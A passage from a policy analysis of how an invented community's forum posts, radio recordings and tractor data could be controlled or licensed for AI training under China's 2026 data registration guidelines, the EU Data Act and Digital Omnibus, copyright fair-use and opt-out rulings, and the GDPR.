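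To also gain the operation right, the developer must turn the posts into a product that does not substantially replace the products or services of the party it collected them from, which most naturally means the forum's operator. A file of old posts is a poor substitute for a place where people talk to each other, so the developer could probably sell the file.

AI training is clearly one of the uses officials have in mind. Wu and Liu (2026), in *56家企业和机构获得我国首批数据产权“身份证”*, report that more than 15 of the first 56 certificates concern AI applications. One covers a robotics dataset from the retailer JD, which plans to train models on it and later open it to other companies and universities. The guidelines contain no rule on trained models. A model might qualify as derived data, meaning data whose content, form or structure has changed substantially, markedly raising its value. The developer could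 then try to register all three rights over the model.

### Five working days to object

Before issuing a certificate, the registry posts a notice for five working days with the applicant's details, the name of the data, a short overview and any restrictions. The application form has a suggested limit of 40 characters for the name, and one of its examples is a national dataset on aerial equipment rental in 2024. A corpus containing the community's posts might appear as "national internet forum text, 2015 to 2025", which would give members no reason to check whether their posts were included. An applicant with a legitimate reason may also ask the registry not to publish the notice.

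An older scheme gives an idea of how much reading this involves. China's intellectual property offices have been registering "data intellectual property" since November 2022 and issued more than 48,000 certificates by the end of 2025, or about 300 a week. If the new registry reached the same pace, somebody in the community would have to read 60 notices every working day. Each overview can be up to 400 characters long, so this would take perhaps an hour a day, and nearly all the notices would concern other people's data.

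An objector must give reasons and supporting material, and the registry has ten working days to investigate. People who miss the notice can still object after the registry issues the certificate, if they provide preliminary evidence of an ownership dispute or an error. If the two sides cannot agree on the registry's conclusion, they can go to court, or to arbitration if they have agreed to it. Interested parties may read and copy the necessary files. The registry has some reason to take objections seriously, because it is liable for damage if it registers an application that does not qualify, either deliberately or through gross negligence.

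But a successful objection only blocks or cancels a certificate. Since registration is voluntary, the developer can train on the posts without one.

### Grounds for refusal

The final guidelines give objectors broader grounds than the April draft did. The draft, which National Law Review's *China’s National Data Administration Issues Draft Guidelines* (2026) translates, required a registry to refuse data that involved national security or state secrets, data from an unlawful source, data in an unresolved ownership dispute, and applications with false evidence. The final text keeps the last three grounds and widens the first to cover any registration that might harm national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights and interests of individuals or organisations.

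"Might harm" is a low threshold, and the new wording would let the elder and an association of speakers each object on their own behalf. The community as a whole is neither an individual nor an organisation, so its shared interest in a ceremony would have to count as part of the public interest. The text is also ambiguous about whether harm from later use of the data counts. It refers to harm from registering the data, so an applicant could argue that a registry entry hurts nobody, whatever a model later does with the recordings.

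The registries that make these decisions are the data exchanges of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People’s Republic of Data* (2026) describes China's exchanges as government-run and its data market as open to commerce but under strict state oversight. The exchanges also benefit from having more data to trade. The April draft forbade registries to provide data for profit. The final text drops that ban and instead forbids them to compromise their impartiality or exploit registration for improper gain.

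Another edit narrowed the rights of data sources. Under the draft, parties that help produce data and authorise someone else by contract to collect it, such as farmers with connected tractors, had a right to "obtain, copy, or transfer" the data. The final version mentions only obtaining it. The loss may be small in practice, because a farmer can still register an operation right over whatever data he obtains and pass it on that way.

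The people who gave advice on the registry were mostly officials and businesses. Xinhua's *China to accelerate building data property rights registration system* (2026) lists the Beijing Internet Court, several local data authorities and business representatives as participants in a January symposium. The public could then comment on the draft from 3 to 19 April.

### What a certificate is worth

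A certificate generally lasts up to five years and lapses unless the holder renews it. The holder can show it to a buyer, lender or accountant as proof of the right, or submit it to a court as evidence. Li Zhenjun of the Beijing exchange says in *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* (Liu Yuanyuan, 2026) that this should reduce lawsuits over unclear ownership.

The guidelines treat registration only as evidence, and according to the National Law Review's commentary, the draft created no new enforcement right. Some scholars wanted registration to have more legal effect. Zhang Suhua, a law professor at Wuhan University, argues in *数据产权登记制度的体系化构建* (2025) that it should determine whether a right holds against third parties, as it does for some kinds of property.

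Most of what is known about such certificates in practice comes from the older data intellectual property scheme, which covers only processed data products and runs in 17 provinces and municipalities. Zhao Jiayi and Cheng Zhiting (2026), in *數據知識產權登記的理論基礎與規範構造*, criticise it for unclear limits on what people can register, inconsistent review and uncertain legal effect. But businesses use it, and Huang, Fan and Song of Zhejiang University count more than 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) in financing and licensing deals connected with it.

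A 2025 survey of 1,049 registrants in Zhejiang, the most active province, found that 91.9% were firms. The researchers suggest this is partly because a dataset must have practical value and an identifiable commercial use to be registered. Those conditions would exclude the ceremony recordings that the community wants nobody to use. Only 171 of the registrants had used their data commercially, and three-quarters of these had built their own products or services from it. Trusts accounted for five of the 171 (2.9%).

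The new registry has started in much the same way. Wu and Liu describe the first 56 recipients as mainly state-owned enterprises, public institutions and private firms. For example, Shenzhen Airlines registered its aircraft maintenance records, which it wants to use to build a fault-prediction service for other airlines.

Huang and colleagues also describe two judgments that show what effect a data intellectual property certificate has in court. In the first, DataTang, a Beijing data company, had registered a corpus of 1,505 hours of recorded speech. A competitor copied about 200 hours of it and displayed them on its website to attract users. The Beijing Internet Court treated the recordings as trade secrets. On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court rejected that reasoning because the 200 hours were no longer secret: DataTang had already published them under a licence that allowed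 only non-commercial use. The court found unfair competition instead, because the competitor had broken the licence terms and taken DataTang's resources for its own advantage. DataTang received 100,000 yuan, about $15,000.

In the other case, a company systematically extracted business analytics from Alibaba's Business Advisor platform and sold them. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court relied on trade secret and unfair competition law, found serious and deliberate misconduct, and awarded the full 30 million yuan (about $4.4 million) that Taobao and its co-plaintiffs claimed. In both cases the certificate served as evidence that the plaintiff had lawfully obtained the data and legitimately controlled it, but the courts based the protection itself on laws that predate the three rights.

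The judgments are therefore less useful to the community than they look. Unfair competition law concerns conduct between businesses, and a village council that wants to keep a ceremony private is not competing with anyone. Trade secret law requires both secrecy and commercial value. The radio recordings were broadcast, so they lost their secrecy more thoroughly than DataTang's 200 hours did, and the private ceremony has no commercial value that its owners would want to claim.

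The licence is the more useful lesson, because the appeal court held the competitor to a term that DataTang had attached to data anyone could download. If the archive published recordings for schools and researchers under a similar licence, a developer that used them commercially would be in a weaker position than if they had come with no terms. If a court awarded the archive DataTang's rate of 500 yuan an hour for all 5,000 hours, the archive would receive 2.5 million yuan, about $370,000. That is about $7 per member, far more than eight cents, but it is only a rough guide because courts don't set damages by the hour.

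### Where the veto comes from

A data holder can veto use only by controlling the copies, because someone else can hold the same registered right over the same data. Nobody acquires rights over data they obtained unlawfully, so an archive that keeps its tapes offline can refuse every developer or set its own price. This is in effect the consent rule. Once the material is online, the free-use rule applies, and developers who crawl it properly may copy and use it for free. If a business takes another's data unfairly, a court can set the price afterwards.

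The guidelines do not ban transfer, and the operation right is meant to let holders sell, license or pledge their data. A natural person may register all three rights over data he lawfully obtained, so the cousin with the old cassette could apply for a certificate and offer the recording to developers. The elders could object that registration might harm their lawful interests, but they would have to see the notice and object within five working days, before he got the certificate.

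Article 21 does contain one veto. When several parties pool their data and their contract does not settle the rights, each may register holding and use rights, but none may register the operation right unless the others agree. Under this default rule, a community archive that processes its own recordings could pool them with a university's data and block the university from registering a right to supply the pooled corpus to others. The university could still train its own model on the corpus, and a contract drafted by its lawyers would probably replace the default rule.

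The rights are deliberately non-exclusive, to address Zhou Hanhua's worry that data would sit idle if several parties held separate rights to it. Under the guidelines, rightholders cannot block one another by registering. The community also loses its veto because the rights are non-exclusive.

Judged by its own aims, the Chinese system is an achievement. Ji (2026) compares the European Union, the United States and China in *The Legal Construction of Data Property Rights* and calls the Chinese framework the "most ambitious attempt to date" to combine privacy, national security and the economic use of data. He finds that the EU leaves the economic use of data largely unaddressed and that the United States relies on contracts and trade secrets without a coherent public framework. He is not entirely satisfied with any of the three. The aims he praises China for balancing do not include giving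 a group a say over what companies do with its data.

A common criticism is that the Data Twenty Measures never settled who holds the three rights. *Exploring the Paradigm of Enterprise Data Protection* asks whether the separation describes functions within a single company or rights held by different parties. The 2026 guidelines allow either, since one party may have all three rights or only one. They don't settle what happens when the holders disagree. If the forum operator wants to license the posts to a developer and the woman who wrote some of them does not, each may have a registered operation right over the same words, and neither right outranks the other. The operator has all the posts, so it will probably be able to license them despite her objection.

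### The community in China

If the community were in China, it could not register anything as a community. Its members could found an association, but the association would have rights only over data that it had lawfully collected, generated or obtained, and others hold most of the existing material. Chinese radio stations are state institutions, so the most likely applicant for the 5,000 hours of recordings is the station that broadcast them. The most likely applicant for the posts is the forum operator. The farmers have the strongest position in the community, because the guidelines recognise their claim to the tractor readings. But those readings are about soil and diesel, so a language model would learn nothing from them about the community's customs.

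The rules apply to all forms of data and don't distinguish between pretraining and post-training, which mostly helps developers. A company that writes 10,000 example answers about minority customs may register all three rights over them because it generated the data itself, even if no member of the community saw any of the answers. If the answers are insulting, an association could object to the certificate, but the company could go on using them.

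Refusal works for little besides recordings that have never left the archive, and it does not affect a model that has already been trained. When a registry cancels a certificate, it removes the entry, but the guidelines do not require anyone to delete files or retrain a model. Copyright is a separate route, and Chinese courts have already ruled on it in cases about training. Payment depends on a contract or a lawsuit. A say in decisions would have required the trustee or something like it. The state's content standards for training data apply regardless of who holds the rights.

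The association's best chance of changing a model's values is to create new data. It could record and transcribe new speech, register all three rights and license the result on conditions. The application form has a field for restrictions, with examples such as which kinds of buyer qualify, whether they may resell the data and whether it may leave the country. The association could add its conditions on example answers and testing there. The registry would publish those terms and the certificate would help prove them, but only the contract would bind the buyer.

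There is a market for such data. Lin Yuchu, whose company Shenyi Technology sells text and recorded speech in many languages, told the *People's Daily* that AI needs material that matches each country's cultural habits and values. One product that uses the company's data is a translation ring that supports more than 120 languages. But a company like that doesn't need the association, because it can pay a few dozen speakers to record for a week, register all three rights over the recordings and sell them to any developer. The association's conditions would not apply to those sales.

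## Check the EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act is largely about data like tractor readings, which were a side matter under China's rules. It has applied since 12 September 2025. Its main chapter covers connected products, meaning anything that records data about its use or surroundings and can transmit it, such as cars, ships, home appliances and farm machines.

The Act divides rights over that data between a user and a data holder. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the machine, so in the invented community that is the farmer. The data holder is normally the manufacturer, which receives the readings from the tractor's sensors.

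### What a farmer can demand

Under Article 4, a farmer can ask the manufacturer for any tractor reading it can easily get. The manufacturer must supply it free of charge, at the same quality it has, and continuously where that is feasible. A contract clause that takes this right away does not bind the farmer. Machines from most small manufacturers are exempt.

Article 5 lets the farmer have the readings sent to someone else, such as a repair shop, an agronomist or an AI developer. The recipient may use them only for purposes agreed with the farmer. It must delete them when they are no longer needed for those purposes, unless the farmer agrees otherwise, and it needs a contract with the farmer before passing them on. The largest platform companies, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which EU law calls gatekeepers, may not receive data this way or pay farmers to hand it over.

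The recipient may have to pay the manufacturer for delivering the data. Under Article 9, the charge must be reasonable and non-discriminatory, and it can include a profit margin. Small and medium-sized companies and non-profit research organisations generally pay only the cost of making the data available. The farmer gets none of this money, and according to the preamble, the charge is not a payment for the data itself. A farmer who wants to be paid has to make a separate deal with the recipient, which the Act allows.

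In return, the manufacturer gets some protection from competitors, because neither the farmer nor the recipient may use the readings to develop a connected product that competes with the tractor. An AI developer could use the readings to train a model that predicts gearbox failures and sell it to farmers across Europe, but a rival could not use them to design a competing tractor. Steering software for another make of tractor would be a hard case, because it could count as a new service, which the Act allows, or as a competing product, which it forbids.

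Public bodies can also require companies to hand over the data. In an emergency such as a flood or an epidemic, they can do this if they can't get the data in time by other means, and larger companies must provide it for free. Outside emergencies, a public body can demand only non-personal data that it needs for a specific legal task, such as producing official statistics, and only after trying everything else, including buying the data at market rates. It then usually pays the company's costs and a reasonable margin. The farmer has no part in the process. But the public body may not use the data in ways incompatible with its stated purpose, so it could not request data to respond to a flood and then use it to build a training corpus.

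### Vetoes, prices and defaults

The table sorts these layers by the kind of protection each gives. A contract default is a rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise.

| Layer | Who decides | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the readings (Article 4) | Farmer | A right that contracts cannot remove, close to a ban on transfer |
| Sharing with a third party (Articles 5 and 9) | Farmer | Veto for the farmer; regulated price for the manufacturer |
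| Sharing with a gatekeeper | Nobody | Ban on transfer |
| Manufacturer's own use of non-personal readings (Article 4(13)) | Farmer, by contract | Contract default of no use |
| Manufacturer's supply of readings to others (Article 4(14)) | Farmer, by contract | Contract default of no supply |
| Building a competing device | Manufacturer | Veto |
| Public body in an emergency | Public body | Price, usually zero |
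| Public body in other exceptional need | Public body | Price of costs plus a margin |

In the second row, the manufacturer has to give up data at a regulated price when a farmer tells it to, which reverses the usual worry about set prices.

The first row is legally uncertain because Article 7 makes any clause that cuts back the farmer's rights non-binding, while the preamble says a business user may accept payment for waiving the right to use or share the data. A farmer who took €200 to give up that right might therefore still have it, and the manufacturer would probably want its money back.

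### Machine readings and almost no language

The main chapter excludes content such as text, sound and video, along with the data a device generates when somebody records, transmits, displays or plays it. Lawmakers wanted to keep the market for such content separate from the market for sensor-equipped machines. The chapter therefore does not cover the community's forum posts and radio recordings, or an interview that a member records on a phone, even if the phone counts as a connected product.

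The Act does not exclude sound. Its preamble lists audio, along with temperature and pressure, among the things a sensor may measure, so a farmer can demand the data from a microphone that detects engine knock. The Act covers speech in the community's language in one case, when a virtual assistant interacts with a connected product. If a farmer tells her tractor in the minority language to raise the plough, she can ask for the record of that command. A voice recording is normally personal data, though, so privacy law would govern what the manufacturer does with it. Such recordings might improve speech recognition, but they would teach a language model almost nothing about funeral rites.

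A second exclusion matters more for industrial AI. Farmers can demand raw readings and readings the manufacturer has cleaned up enough to be usable, but not what it has inferred from those readings through further investment, typically with proprietary algorithms. Suppose the manufacturer trains a model on data from 100,000 tractors and uses it to forecast yields. Each farmer can get the moisture and speed readings from her own tractor, but she has no right to the forecast, and presumably none to the model, unless her contract provides for it.

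The EU Data Act governs the main source of training data for models that schedule maintenance or plan spraying, because these models learn largely from machine readings. A developer can train a language model on ten trillion tokens of web text without using any data that the Act's main chapter covers.

One smaller chapter does cover text and recordings. Article 13 applies to contracts between businesses about access to any private-sector data, and if one business imposes an unfair term on another, the term does not bind the second business. A term is presumed unfair if it lets the business that imposed it use the other's data in a way that significantly harms the other's legitimate interests. Suppose the community has a private, professionally run archive, and an AI company offers it a standard licence that permits unlimited reuse. The archive might be able to challenge that clause later,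 but only if it had tried to negotiate. Article 13 also exempts terms that define a contract's main subject, and the permitted uses may be the main subject of a data licence. If a developer crawls the archive's website without a licence, the archive has no contract to challenge.

### A veto inside a sales contract

Of the Act's provisions, Article 4(13) looks most like a veto over training. A manufacturer may use non-personal readings only under a contract with the user, so without one it cannot train on them, even though they are on its own servers. China's registry would let the manufacturer register all three rights over the same readings, whereas EU lawmakers state in the preamble that they are giving data holders no new right to use the data.

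But the contract can be the one the farmer signs to buy the tractor, as the preamble expressly allows. The clause must be clear about what the data will be used for, which can include developing new products, and any later change needs the farmer's informed agreement.

Suppose a farmer values a tractor at €10,000 more than its price. She would pay €400 to keep the manufacturer from using her readings, which are worth €150 to the manufacturer. If she could refuse the clause allowing that use and still buy the tractor, she would, and the manufacturer would not offer enough to change her mind. If the clause comes with the tractor, she signs, because she is still €9,600 better off. She loses €400 and the manufacturer gains €150, so the net loss over 2,000 such sales is €500,000.

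A competitor selling an equally good tractor without the clause could win her business, so the strength of the veto depends on how many manufacturers there are. Lawmakers note in the preamble that contracts may not do enough for users in sectors where a few manufacturers dominate.

A farmer who has signed still has some protection. The manufacturer may not use the readings to undermine her commercial position, for instance by checking how well her farm is doing before making an offer for her crop. She could also invoke Article 13, since she buys the tractor as a business and the data clause is not the main subject of the sale. But she must first have tried and failed to change the clause, and few people negotiate data clauses at a dealership. The preamble recommends giving users a technical interface for granting and withdrawing permission, which would come much closer to a real veto, but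 the binding articles do not require one. They do forbid manufacturers to make a user's choices "unduly difficult", and a court might decide that an all-or-nothing sale does so.

The veto is stronger for tractors that farmers bought before the Act applied. Those farmers already have the machine, so they lose little by refusing new terms, unless the manufacturer ties the terms to a software service they need. According to *Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst et al., 2026), a European Law Institute paper, EU-based holders of data from connected vehicles, for example, had to stop using it for AI development and other innovation from 12 September 2025 unless they could agree new terms with the users. A tractor manufacturer that wants to keep using the data in this way therefore has to ask the farmers. The paper treats the rule as a handicap for European industry, partly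 because a drafting error may let comparable companies outside the EU escape it.

There is little evidence on how often users have refused. Wendehorst and her co-authors describe a legal consequence, which doesn't show that any manufacturer actually stopped using data. Official statistics are unlikely to settle this, because national authorities report to the Commission how often companies refused to share data, but nobody has to count the users who refused to let a company use it. The Commission's evaluation of the Act is due by September 2028.

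So Article 4(13) effectively lets farmers stop the manufacturer from using non-personal data from a tractor they already own, but when they buy a new one, the manufacturer's standard terms will usually include permission to use it.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* explains that the package would merge several data laws into the Data Act and amend EU privacy law. The most important change for farmers concerns trade secrets.

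At present, a manufacturer cannot refuse a request just because the readings contain a trade secret. It has to identify the secret and agree on confidentiality measures with the farmer. If they cannot agree, or if the farmer breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the data containing the secret. Even with measures in place, it may refuse in exceptional circumstances if it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. It must notify the national authority of a refusal.

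The Commission's proposal adds another ground for refusal, explained in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). A manufacturer could refuse to share data if it shows a high risk that its secrets will reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection, including countries whose laws are strong but poorly enforced. Many leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so manufacturers could often try this argument.

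Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* lists Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Portugal among the governments asking for stronger protection. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the member states' compromise text drops the condition of exceptional circumstances and lowers "highly likely" to "likely". It also turns the factors a manufacturer must currently address to prove the damage into mere examples.

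In comments to the Council of the EU, Czechia objected that this would make the exception widely applicable and undermine the Act's main principles. Czechia, the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece preferred an earlier draft. The dispute reopens a bargain from 2023. The Council's *Guidance for further work* (2026) describes that bargain as a balance between protecting trade secrets and supplying enough good data for AI, research and innovation, which leaves out the user's control over the data.

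Greenberg Traurig also reports that the text does not change the contract requirement, so a manufacturer would still need a licence from the user. Wendehorst and her co-authors would replace Article 4(13) and (14), which they call convoluted, with a separate Article 3a on the data holder's own use. They present this as a rewording, but two of their other proposals go further. One would put personal and non-personal data under a single set of basic rules, with privacy law applying on top. If those rules kept the contract requirement, it would extend to voice commands. The other would remove the Act's retroactive effect, which could take the veto away from the farmers whose veto is strongest.

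EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, opposes the whole package. It argues that the proposal weakens user control and presents a shift in power as simplification. The parts it criticises most include three new chapters, but these deal mostly with data intermediaries, data localisation and the reuse of public-sector data, so they have little to do with a farmer's request for her readings. The broader right to refuse requests on trade-secret grounds supports EDRi's complaint better, because it would let the manufacturer block requests that it must grant today.

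None of this is law as of early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this position would also change privacy law to open more personal data to AI training. Member states must next negotiate with the Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but the Parliament isn't ready. Its committees on industry and on civil liberties share the file and have had a draft report since June. Work then paused after a split in the Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. In March, EU leaders called for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks out of reach. Until the two sides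 agree, farmers keep the rights lawmakers gave them in 2023.

### Two thousand farmers

Each user can exercise these rights, but the community as such cannot. A hired worker who drives someone else's tractor is not a user, even though the tractor's readings record his working day, so he has to rely on privacy law. The elder and the teenager have no rights under the Act unless they own or lease a connected machine.

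The farmers can act together, though. Article 5 lets someone make requests on a user's behalf, and users can complain collectively to the national authority and challenge its decisions in court through a representative. Consumer organisations can also enforce the Data Act through group lawsuits, but these don't cover a farmer who buys a tractor for her farm, because she is not a consumer.

Each farmer in a cooperative could request her own readings for free under Article 4 and pass them to the cooperative, so nobody would pay the manufacturer for delivery. The cooperative could then license the pooled readings. EU lawmakers foresaw pooling for machine learning, on condition that users keep full control over whether their data is included and on what commercial terms. A majority of members therefore could not license the readings of a farmer who refuses. Separate EU rules cover companies that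 run such pools as a business, and competition law still applies if the farmers agree on a common price.

They could also refuse the manufacturer's terms together. If the manufacturer has 100,000 connected tractors in Europe, the community's 2,000 are 2% of them. That is a small share, though it is 5,000 times the community's share of the text in a ten-trillion-token corpus. Refusing would matter most if the community farms steep hillside plots that few other tractors work, because the manufacturer could not easily replace those readings.

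The Act covers machine readings whether a developer uses them in pretraining or post-training. The developer of a farming chatbot might use them in post-training to help write example answers about soil or machinery. The farmers' rights don't cover the recordings or the forum posts.

The farmers can refuse, be paid and take part in decisions, but each of these depends on a contract. Their strongest tool is the rule that a recipient may use the readings only for the agreed purposes, because it can still apply after a model has been trained on them. If a recipient breaks the rule, Article 11 provides for deletion and compensation. It can also require the recipient to stop offering or using products and services built on knowledge from the data, if there is a serious risk of significant harm or the measure would not be disproportionate. A trained model plausibly falls under this, and China's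 registration guidelines have nothing comparable. But Article 11 is unclear about when the farmer, rather than the manufacturer, may make these demands, and it is one of the articles Wendehorst and her co-authors want to redraft. A court might also find it disproportionate to withdraw a whole model over 2% of its data. If the manufacturer itself trains on readings without a contract, Article 11 doesn't apply, and the farmer has to go to the authority or an ordinary court.

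Readings from the community's tractors can affect the values reflected in a model's farming advice. If the model was trained only on data from big, flat farms, its advice may put yield first and treat hillside plots as a problem to fix. The tractor readings could make that advice fit the community better, but they would not affect how a general chatbot describes the community's customs.

The farmers could still bargain with the readings. They could offer them to a company building a farm assistant, on condition that the assistant speaks the community's language and that members test its answers before release. Gatekeepers could not accept, so the offer would have to go to a smaller developer. Only the people who signed could hold the developer to those conditions, so whether the assistant describes the spring festival correctly would depend on the tractor owners thinking to ask for that.

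## Check copyright and privacy law, and what a court can order after training

The Data Act's main chapter leaves out text and recordings, which language models learn from, but copyright and privacy law cover them. Copyright lets the person who wrote a forum post control who copies it. Privacy law, which in Europe mostly means the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives rights to anyone the post identifies, whether or not they wrote it. A developer that trains on the community's forum copies posts and handles personal data, so it has to comply with both.

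### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone copy works to mine them for patterns. The copier needs lawful access, may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires, and must leave out any work whose rightholder has expressly reserved the right to mine it. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. The directive predates ChatGPT, and lawyers disagreed about whether Article 4 covered AI training until the AI Act of 2024 required developers of general-purpose models to adopt a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

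The clause on reservations is short and hard to apply. *A Thousand Times No*, a published panel discussion among lawyers and industry representatives (Rendle, Archer and colleagues), raises the questions of who counts as a rightholder, what counts as an express reservation and what a machine can read. German courts considered some of these questions when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. LAION had copied his picture from a stock photo library whose terms of use included a sentence in ordinary language banning bots. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research. It added that the sentence was a good enough opt-out, and that a library with only a non-exclusive licence could declare one. Hamburg's appeal court also ruled for LAION, in December 2025, but was stricter about the sentence,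 because nobody had shown that software could act on such wording when LAION copied the picture in 2021.

If the regional court is right about licensees, the operator of the community's forum could opt out for all its users at once. A user who writes "no AI training" under her posts is in a much weaker position after the appeal ruling.

Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, but the code is vague about every other method of opting out. A robots.txt file covers only the site that hosts it, so it doesn't protect a forum member's post once another site quotes it or a pirate site copies the whole forum. Thomas Sullivan, a lawyer on the panel who represents rightholders, reports the same complaint about metadata, which tends to disappear as works move from site to site. Some crawlers have also collected pages for both search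 engines and AI training, so a forum that blocked them risked disappearing from search results.

The research exception has no opt-out, so a university with lawful access to the forum may mine it for scientific research even if every member objects. This weakens the community's bargaining position with developers that need text in its language, which is where that position looked strongest.

### Fair use in American courts

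The United States has no statutory opt-out. In a draft report of May 2025, the US Copyright Office rejected the idea as inconsistent with the principle that using someone's work requires consent. American developers rely instead on fair use. The author's objection is not among the four factors judges weigh under this defence, which are the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

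Two San Francisco judges ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use but that building a library from pirate sites was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their sales, and he suggested that better-prepared authors would often win. Both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out.

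The piracy finding led Anthropic to settle for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the deal final approval in July 2026. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 per book. Authors or publishers had claimed 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. The settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case, and the judge rejected objections that it was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

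The figure of $3,000 a book is a poor guide to what a community could get for thousands of forum posts, because the class covered only books whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in good time. An author who registers too late generally cannot claim statutory damages, which start at $750 per work, and has to prove an actual loss or a share of the developer's profits. Hardly anybody registers a forum post, and authors who don't sell their posts have no lost sales to prove.

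The first appeal ruling came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defence. Ross, a start-up that has since closed, had trained a competing search engine on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross's product did not generate text, and according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed this. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightholders' group, expects the reasoning to spread. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the headnotes should not have had copyright protection.

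The trial court held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" to count as harm, as quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). This could matter to a small language. Companies buy recordings and text in such languages, so the community could say that free copying destroys a market it might have entered. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this kind of argument, reasoning that copyright gives authors no entitlement to a market for training licences. The argument also conflicts with the community's wishes for the ceremony recordings, since the community would have to complain of losing sales it never wanted to make.

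Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will rule next on whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. He has about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before him, including those of the New York Times and the Authors Guild, and in September 2026 both sides asked him to decide without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs. The US government filed one in favour of fair use. Much of the argument is about "market dilution", the theory that a flood of AI-written books hurts authors even if no single book copies theirs. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, opposes the theory for fear that it would spread to ordinary human borrowing. More cases are coming whichever way Stein rules. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight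 new AI lawsuits that month.

### Is a trained model a copy?

If a finished model contains copies of the works it was trained on, every company that distributes it may be infringing copyright, and a rights holder's refusal can still apply to those copies. Two European courts ruled on whether a model contains such copies within a week of each other in November 2025, and they reached opposite conclusions.

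Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it happened in Britain. It still argued that the model was an infringing copy brought into the country from abroad. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model does not store the pictures. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point and later got permission to appeal.

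The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the model contained the lyrics and was therefore itself a reproduction of them. The court also held that the opt-out exception covers analysing texts but not memorising them, so the exception did not protect OpenAI.

The Munich ruling helps people whose text a model has memorised. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, such as the lyrics of a hit song posted on hundreds of websites. A model is unlikely to reproduce word for word a forum post that appears once in ten trillion tokens, so the post's author would struggle to prove memorisation, which GEMA did with a simple prompt.

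China's best-known ruling concerns Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users of a Hangzhou AI platform had uploaded pictures of him to train small add-on models, which other users could use to generate more. In December 2024, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld a judgment against the platform, with damages of 30,000 yuan (about $4,400), because the platform should have noticed and stopped the infringement. The courts treated training more leniently than generating and spreading infringing pictures. So for a community in China, copyright adds little to the three data rights when developers crawl its forum.

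### Objecting on privacy grounds

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for handling personal data. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" rather than consent. To use this ground, a company must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, accepted in December 2024 that developing an AI model can pass this test, depending on the case. In May 2025, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. One of its reasons was that users could object.

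A person who objects under Article 21 of the GDPR must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. The elder whose ceremony appears in a forum post can use this right even though he didn't write the post. None of the regimes covered so far gives him as direct a right. But he has to know about the post and the developer, and he has to tell the developer who he is so that it can find him in its files. The GDPR protects only living, identifiable people, so a description of the ceremony that identifies nobody is not personal data, even if the community objects to it.

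The community has better protection under Article 9, which restricts data that reveals someone's ethnic origin or religion, as much of what members write about their customs does. A company normally needs explicit consent or a specific exception, such as the person having manifestly made the information public. A member who posts about her own faith has probably met that exception, but she cannot meet it on her neighbour's behalf.

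The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change both rules. A new Article 88c would state that companies may pursue AI development as a legitimate interest, subject to the usual balancing test, and would give people an unconditional right to object. Another change would allow sensitive data to remain in a training set if the developer had tried to avoid it and removing it would take disproportionate effort. Neither change is law yet.

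A right to object without giving reasons would be easier to use than today's, but it would protect only people who hear about it and object individually. Article 9 also protects people who never hear about the right to object, so the community would probably be worse off overall after the exchange.

### Reform proposals, sorted by rule

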